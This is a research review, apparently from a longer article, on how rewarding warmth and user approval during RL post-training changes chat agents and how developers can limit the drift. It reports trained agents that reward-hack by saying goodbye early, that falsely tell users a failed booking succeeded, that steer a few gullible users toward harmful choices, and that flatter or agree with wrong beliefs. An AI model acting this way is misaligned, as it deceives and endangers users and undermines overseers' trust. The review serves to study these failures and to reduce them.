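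Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy began reward hacking by saying goodbye in conversations that weren't over. In one example, a returning user said hello and the model replied that it had been nice chatting. The policy also asked only about half as many follow-up questions, which would be a bad result for the shop's agent because it might never ask about the missed insulin dose.

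As expected, replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The safety score also fell. Han and colleagues noticed that the reward model gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely reward a refusal with a heart. The model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the heart reward would not have stopped the agent from pleasing a customer with a wrong delivery date.

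Yet in a test before anyone trained on it, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. None of those versions had been trained to raise that score. Like the judges that Zhang and colleagues tried for their companion chatbot, the reward model was accurate until a policy started to optimise against it.

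### Misleading only the users who reward it

Averages over millions of users can also hide harm to a few of them. In an older experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how training on user feedback can produce such harm (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs up or down after short conversations. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

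In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor feedback when the agent admitted the error, and within a few rounds it was telling them the booking had gone through. The shop's agent could learn to lie in the same way about a replacement parcel. The researchers then used another model to filter out training conversations it classified as harmful. This stopped the lying, but the agent learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to notice.

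In a therapy setting, most simulated users gave the agent good feedback for sound advice. A few, whose backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging a harmful wish such as returning to drugs. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the agent learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. Williams and colleagues got similar results when the backgrounds didn't explicitly say that anyone was gullible.

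RL had therefore created a rare failure in a model that had behaved almost faultlessly in this setting. If one conversation in twenty is about a personal problem, and one in fifty of those involves such a user, the situation arises once in a thousand conversations, and the trained model often handles it badly. Yet the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

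The goblins spread to contexts where no reward had favoured them, whereas the harmful advice in the therapy setting stayed confined to a few users. One likely reason is that the Nerdy reward did not penalise goblins elsewhere, while ordinary users in the therapy setting gave bad feedback whenever they received the harmful advice. That feedback would have trained the model to treat the two groups of users differently. If so, a broad reward that punishes a bad habit in most conversations may leave it intact in those where it is still rewarded.

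All of this took place in simulation, and Williams and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users are typical. But the same result could occur with only a small group of real users who reward bad advice, and GPT-4o's update makes it easy to believe that such a group exists.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

None of these rewards was purely about tone, because users react to what an agent tells them as well as to how it sounds. A cleaner test changes only the tone of the training data. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Because they used SFT, the study is direct evidence about training for warmth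 but only indirect evidence about rewarding it.

They then gave the models factual, medical and conspiracy-related questions. The original models answered between 4% and 35% wrongly, depending on the task. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 percentage points in the warm models, but the average increase was 7.4. It depended on what else the user had written:

| Message | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
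|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With deference or admiration towards the model | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For example, when a user said they were feeling down and believed the Earth was flat, a warm model agreed that it was. The figures come from several statistical models, so the small differences between the last three rows don't mean much. The pattern is still a concern for a support agent, because customers are often upset and sometimes wrong about what the shop owes them.

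Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. They did about as well as before on general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. This is evidence against simple forgetting in the larger models. The most informative check was to fine-tune three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in itself didn't explain the damage.

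Training a model to use warmer wording may make it less accurate because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other in writing, and the model may have learned to associate the two. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), which measures how training on one trait affects 23 others, sets out several rival explanations for such effects. In one, the model mainly learns the simplest feature of the data, such as its tone. In another, training shifts the model along a few broad personality traits from pretraining. The second would be worse for a developer, because training for a friendly tone would then tend to change the model's character as well, making it more reluctant to say no.

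### The case that the two need not conflict

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth has taken the blame for damage that fine-tuning does anyway. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a version with the original replies left as they were. Averaging the scores they report on the same four tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used gives:

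| Model | Before SFT | SFT, original tone | SFT, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 62% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65% | 51% | 58% |

The warm versions did no worse than those with the original tone, and for DeepSeek they did clearly better. This suggests that much of the loss came from training on ChatGPT conversations that had little to do with the tests.

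The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues' three models each had about 8 billion. Small models may suffer from almost any fine-tuning, which would hide a smaller effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues also did not test their original-tone models on questions from sad or mistaken users, where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects.

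A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about tone. Shi and colleagues made a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and had GPT-4o answer every prompt twice. In one version all the answers were warm. In the other the tone suited the subject: direct for maths, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Both did much less damage than the ChatGPT conversations. On most tests the difference between them was small or varied by model, but on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it was consistent:

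| Model | Before SFT | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Applying warmth everywhere lowered honesty in all three models. The paper sets out to defend warmth, but this result is some of the best evidence against using it in every reply. The paper supports the narrower claim in its conclusion, that developers can reduce the harm by making a model warm only where warmth helps. The same approach worked in a prompt. When GPT-4o mini was told to be warm in every reply, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. When it was told to be warm only about emotional matters, it scored 75%. The test requires an exact match with the expected answer, so some of the drop may reflect chattier wording.

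Other work shows that a reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. *FIGS* (2026) built 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other took the user's side. An existing sycophancy scorer also flagged some warm replies that the paper's own judge cleared, including one that told the user they had caused real harm. Part of the apparent link between warmth and sycophancy may therefore come from scorers that mistake warmth for sycophancy. Such scoring mistakes can't explain the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found, since those were wrong answers to factual questions.

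The separation seems to exist inside models as well. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that false agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise correspond to distinct directions in a model's activations, which researchers can strengthen or weaken one at a time. Training that increases or reduces one of these behaviours may therefore not change the others.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating sycophancy when there is no right answer, divides sycophancy into three facets. People associated one facet, excitement, with positive qualities in the AI, and sycophancy scores were also linked to empathy scores. If users partly experience sycophancy as warmth, a reward built from their ratings will keep encouraging both, even if a careful writer could separate them.

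There is still little direct evidence on the effects of a tone reward in RL. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 emotional messages, using a judge that scored how well each reply showed understanding of the user and responded to their needs. The judge also assessed accuracy, but had no correct answers to check against. On a test of counselling replies, the empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Scores for maths and resistance to common falsehoods stayed the same, but trivia fell from 35% to 29% and honesty on MASK from 26% to 20%. The fall in honesty is about eight questions out of 125, in a single run. Still, losses in recall and candour with general reasoning intact are what one would expect from drift.

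Rewarding some traits can also improve others. In an OpenAI study, RL on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness improved the model's behaviour on other kinds of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 steps of GRPO, and the trained model was also more resistant to prompts that pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. They got much weaker results on other models, which they attributed to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

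## Ways to limit drift during training

Vetoes catch only habits someone has already noticed, and binary or reference-based rewards delay reward hacking without preventing it. The usual protection against habits nobody foresaw, such as the goblins, is the KL penalty, because it penalizes any departure from the reference model.

### What a verbal tic costs under the KL penalty

Suppose 0.1% of the SFT model's replies contain the word "goblin" and RL raises the share to 1%. The cheapest way to do this is to make the goblin replies more common and leave everything else in proportion. The divergence then depends only on the two shares:

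$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.023 - 0.009 = 0.014$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for the tenfold rise is 0.0007 of reward per reply. If the reward gives goblin replies a bonus of $b$, the average reward rises by $0.009\,b$, which outweighs the penalty once $b$ exceeds about 0.08. The optimal share of goblin replies is about 1% at a bonus of 0.12, 5% at 0.2 and 29% at 0.3.

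Repairing the stock apology by raising the natural opening from 10% of replies to 45% produces a divergence of 0.41 nats, about 29 times as much as the goblins do. The penalty therefore resists this repair, which the shop wants, much more strongly than it resists the unwanted goblins.

Counting words across many replies works better, because the tiny evidence in each reply adds up. The KL divergence is also the average log-odds evidence per reply that the policy has changed. Over 1,000 replies, 0.014 nats per reply adds up to 14 nats, or odds of about a million to one for someone who knows which word to look for. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) builds a training method on a similar idea, in which an imaginary monitor tests whether the policy's outputs still match the reference model's.

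A simpler monitor could raise an alarm when a word expected once in 1,000 rollouts appears at least five times. It would catch a rise to 1% of rollouts about 97% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per word. Tracking 10,000 such words would produce about 40 false alarms, and a second sample would clear nearly all of them. Paech and colleagues similarly rank word pairs by how overused they are compared with human text. They list pairs that never occur in their human text separately, because the usual ratio would divide by zero. Such counts take almost no compute, but they miss an idea that the agent expresses in new words each time.

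### Choosing β

A larger $\beta$ suppresses the tic, but it also preserves the robotic phrasing. In this table the natural opening starts at 10% of replies and earns 0.3 more than the stock apology, while goblins start at 0.1% and earn a bonus of 0.12:

| $\beta$ | Natural opening | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.33% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.11% |

No option in the table is ideal. The KL penalty can favour the repair over the tic only as far as the reward already does, because the optimum depends on each reward divided by $\beta$. The penalty also makes it harder to remove rare failures that the SFT model already had. Zhao and colleagues note that once training with a KL penalty is near its optimum, making bad outputs even rarer must lower the average return after the penalty is subtracted.

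When Motwani and colleagues added a KL term to their story-writing method, its win rate over the original model fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, so nearly all of the improvement was lost.

Developers usually choose $\beta$ by rule of thumb or by trying several values. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained with a value of 0.001. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a maths model until just before its score on unseen problems began to fall, then continued training with different values of $\beta$. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a value of 1 prevented it but stopped the model from improving. Training with a tone reward probably involves the same trade-off, though these values don't carry over because the reward has a different scale.

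Some researchers attribute part of the drift to the direction of the KL divergence used in the penalty. The standard penalty is large when the policy writes what the reference model seldom writes, but small when the policy drops things the reference model often writes. If the SFT model has ten equally common openings and the policy keeps only one, the penalty is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, or 0.12 of reward at $\beta = 0.05$. In the other direction, the divergence would be infinite. Their remedy is to include one correct reply from the reference model in every group of rollouts, so that training keeps reinforcing what the model already did well. This requires checking that the reply is correct, which is easy in maths but hard for tone.

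A penalty can also fail because of how someone programmed it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined the common ways of adding it. The simplest estimate of the divergence is the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the policy's own replies. If a developer adds that estimate directly to the loss, its average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

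The penalty then does nothing on average, whatever the value of $\beta$, although the divergence in the training logs still looks plausible. Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient. The version that GRPO made popular uses another estimate and has a biased gradient, though it trained stably. In maths experiments on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the correct version gave better results, including on subjects outside the training data.

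Instead of adjusting $\beta$, some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, so the penalty restrains only changes since the last reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than lowering $\beta$ over time. If every stage reaches its optimum, though, $i$ stages give the same result as one stage with $\beta$ divided by $i$. For example, a goblin bonus of 0.05, with $\beta$ also at 0.05, multiplies the odds of a goblin by $e$ at each stage. Five stages raise the share from 0.1% to 13%, even though no single stage looks alarming. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the original SFT model and compare word counts against it.

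*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) has the reference model make minimal corrections to the policy's replies and keeps the policy close to the corrected versions. The constraint tightens when replies get worse and relaxes when they improve. On dialogue and programming tasks, this allowed higher rewards without instability. It would help less with a verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins, because the reference model would have to correct individual replies in which a single mention is harmless.

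### Rewards for variety

Eight replies that all open with the same apology can each deserve a good score, so a reward must score the replies together to penalise the repetition. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls training on rewards for whole sets "set reinforcement learning" when scores for single replies can't express the goal. In the version that *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses, every reply in a set gets the same credit, even if seven use the stock apology and one doesn't. The better opening becomes more likely only because sets that contain it score higher on average, so learning takes many sets.

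Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give each reply its own credit. A trained classifier decides which replies to a prompt mean the same thing, and the reward is

$$r_i = \text{quality}_i \times \frac{\text{number of other replies that differ from } i}{n-1}$$

If all eight openings have a quality of 0.8, each of the seven stock ones scores $0.8 \times 1/7 \approx 0.11$ and the natural one scores 0.8.

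They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts and compared the method, DARLING, with ordinary GRPO:

| Model | Training | Different meanings among replies | Different four-word sequences | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| | GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
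| | GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

GRPO removed three fifths of the smaller model's variety in meaning but barely changed its variety in four-word sequences, so a developer who measured only wording would have missed the loss. DARLING restored the variety in meaning and also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

One of the paper's examples is less reassuring. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" in all four replies. The DARLING model names three different shops across four replies, but adds a long explanation each time.

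Multiplying quality by diversity can also favour a wrong answer when only one answer is right. Suppose seven replies correctly give thirty days for a refund and get a quality of 1, while one says sixty days and gets 0.2 from a lenient judge. After multiplying by diversity, the correct replies score 0.14 each and the false one scores 0.2. This can't happen in maths, because wrong answers score zero.

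*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore pays for diversity only above a threshold of quality. Its method, MoDA, samples five replies from the frozen original model, scores them, and sets the threshold for that prompt at

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average scores. A reply above $\tau$ earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest other reply. Separate penalties cover excessive length, switching language and odd formatting, which are cheap ways to look different.

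The threshold can be low. If the five scores are 2, 5, 6, 6 and 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, so one bad reply from the original model allows others nearly as bad to pass. For the refund question, the shop would do better to turn off the bonus.

MoDA makes that possible by tying variety to an instruction in the prompt. During training, the model writes six replies, each with a different instruction such as "You are role 3", and learns to make them differ. Without such an instruction, it responds in its usual way. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards with the roles. Its average score on seven general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. The shop could assign a random role to each conversation that begins with a complaint and none to questions about policy.

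There is less evidence from dialogue. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines comparisons between replies with a group diversity reward in role-play, and reports better quality and more variety than strong RL baselines. *Creative Priming* (2026) has an optional reward for moving away from what the reference model would write, the reverse of a KL penalty. This would discourage an agent's stock phrases, but it would also remove the constraint that keeps the rest of its behavior from drifting.

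None of these rewards would have detected the goblins early. If 1% of replies contain the word, a group of eight replies includes two or more that contain it only 0.3% of the time. Group rewards work for a phrase that appears in most replies to the same prompt. To find a rarer tic, the developer has to compare thousands of conversations, using word counts or a regularly retrained classifier.

### Revising the rubric during training

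People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate what the policy will learn to exploit. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates reading rollouts and rewriting the criteria. At each training step, one language model writes a diagnosis of every rollout, noting any signs of reward hacking and any criterion that may have encouraged them. Another summarises the diagnoses and looks up recent summaries and similar problems from earlier in training. It can then add a criterion against a new fault, raise the standard once the policy meets the old one, or leave the rubric unchanged.

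They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps. This comparison separates the value of a better rubric from the value of changing it along the way:

| Rubric | Science (GPQA) | Medicine (HealthBench) | WritingBench | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 | 40.8 |
| Revised without memory of earlier steps | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 | 40.9 |
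| Final version, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 | 41.7 |
| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 | 41.8 |

Revising the rubric without memory hardly helped. With memory, most of the gain came from the better final rubric, since training again from the start with that version achieved nearly as much. Constantly changing the rubric does not seem essential, at least for benchmark scores. A developer could run the system once, read the final rubric, correct it by hand and keep it for later runs.

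The system processes about 2.7 million tokens per step, or roughly a billion over the run. Revising the rubric in parallel with training added only about 5% to the running time, compared with 92% when training waited for each new rubric. The quality of the diagnoses is a more serious limit. By default the same model, gpt-oss-120b, scores and diagnoses the rollouts, so it can miss the same fault twice. The main results are benchmark scores, which don't measure how much reward hacking or unwanted drift the revisions prevented.

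### Tying a trait to its prompt

The Nerdy reward was meant to affect replies under one system prompt, but the habits it reinforced spread to replies under others. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop an unwanted trait from spreading by explicitly asking for it during training. For example, a developer who knows that the reward favours flattery can add "Flatter the customer" to the training prompts, then remove the instruction before release.

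The method works by leaving the model less to learn. In SFT, an example of a trait pushes the model toward that trait roughly in proportion to one minus the trait's current probability. If the model would flatter 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. In RL, if every rollout in a group is flattering, differences in reward within the group can't reinforce flattery. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues found that an instruction works only if its meaning fits the trait, which supports this explanation. They also found side effects. Inoculating a model against writing in Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capitals, for no clear reason.

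The instruction must not also bring out the good trait. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, uses a simple model to describe the balance required. Under the instruction, the language model should show plenty of the bad trait and little of the good one, so that training can still teach the good trait. What it learns must also carry over when the instruction is removed. Developers can measure how strongly a candidate instruction brings out each trait before starting a training run.

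Tan and colleagues tested only SFT. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied inoculation to RL on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the test. Two Qwen models used the loophole almost every time while the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. However, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in RL. They also report that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

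Another weakness is that users can type the instruction themselves. Africa and Holmes trained models on reckless advice with an English inoculation prompt, and on good examples without the prompt. In the settings where the test was informative, 12% to 32% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned when a user typed the prompt. The figure dropped to at most 8% when they replaced the English prompt with a new token that stood for the trait and deleted the token before release.

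The new token did much less against the traits that matter most for tone. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B without any special prompt from the user:

| Trait | No inoculation | English prompt | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric (score out of 100) | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

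On another model, OLMo, the English prompt didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers either (14.7%, compared with 14.9% without inoculation). Inoculation also hides a trait without deleting it. In two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could partly restore the trait, even without the token.

A more direct way to limit playfulness to the Nerdy prompt is to also train on ordinary conversations and reward plain replies there. Africa and Holmes made such examples half of their training data. This method requires extra rollouts or examples, and it works only for contexts the developer remembers to include.

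### Auditing each reward signal

Once someone suspects a habit, an audit like OpenAI's for goblins can find the reward behind it. For each reward signal $k$, the auditor compares the scores of outputs with and without the feature on the same task:

$$\Delta_k = \text{average over tasks of}\;\left(\bar r_k^{\text{ with}} - \bar r_k^{\text{ without}}\right)$$

Comparing rollouts within the same task matters because a fantasy story may both contain more goblins and score higher than an answer to a tax question. Each reward signal also needs to be scored separately, since a bonus in a small component can disappear in the total. The developer therefore has to store every reward component for every rollout, which is easy if planned in advance.

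An early audit is harder because few replies mention goblins. Suppose replies with a goblin score 0.05 higher on average, and the difference in score between two replies to the same task has a standard deviation of 0.5. A reliable test then needs about 800 pairs of replies, one with a goblin and one without. Collecting them takes around 10,000 groups of eight rollouts if 1% of replies mention goblins, and around 100,000 if 0.1% do. The developer can instead have a language model add a goblin to 800 ordinary replies, or replace existing goblins with another metaphor, and score both versions. Rewriting also isolates the word from the playful style around it, which OpenAI's comparison could not do.

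An audit measures only the features that someone has named. OpenAI first checked for goblins only because a researcher had asked. Word counts can help find candidates, but not behaviors such as giving in when the customer is angry. To find those, someone has to read conversations or write a test.

### Filtering model-written data

Developers can also filter a model's rollouts before reusing them as SFT data for its successor. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data, so removing nine tenths of the unwanted mentions of goblins should reduce how often the next model learns to make them by about the same proportion. OpenAI gives no figure for the effect of its own filter on creature words.

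A filter that removes every example containing an overused word also removes good examples. Most mentions of frogs in OpenAI's data were legitimate, and so is a goblin in a story that a user requested. Removing only enough examples to make the word about as common as in comparable human text would do less damage. Neither approach removes the same idea expressed in other words, and models told to avoid overused character names have concentrated on new ones. A filter also can't help a model that has already trained on the data, as GPT-5.5 had.

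### Tests that can block a release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It said it would now block launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

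A test that compares each version only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken customer in 5% of 1,000 test conversations, and each update adds one percentage point. The sampling error on the difference between two versions is also about one point, so each update passes the test. After five updates the rate has doubled to 10%, which a comparison with the original version would show clearly. This danger is realistic, since GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT.

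OpenAI's later record is mixed. Employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins while testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the product to deal with them. That was reasonable for a harmless tic, but it left the habit in the model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI was evidently willing to hold back a major model over its behaviour, but the reported faults were much more serious than a change of tone. The case therefore doesn't show whether excessive warmth or flattery alone would now stop a launch.
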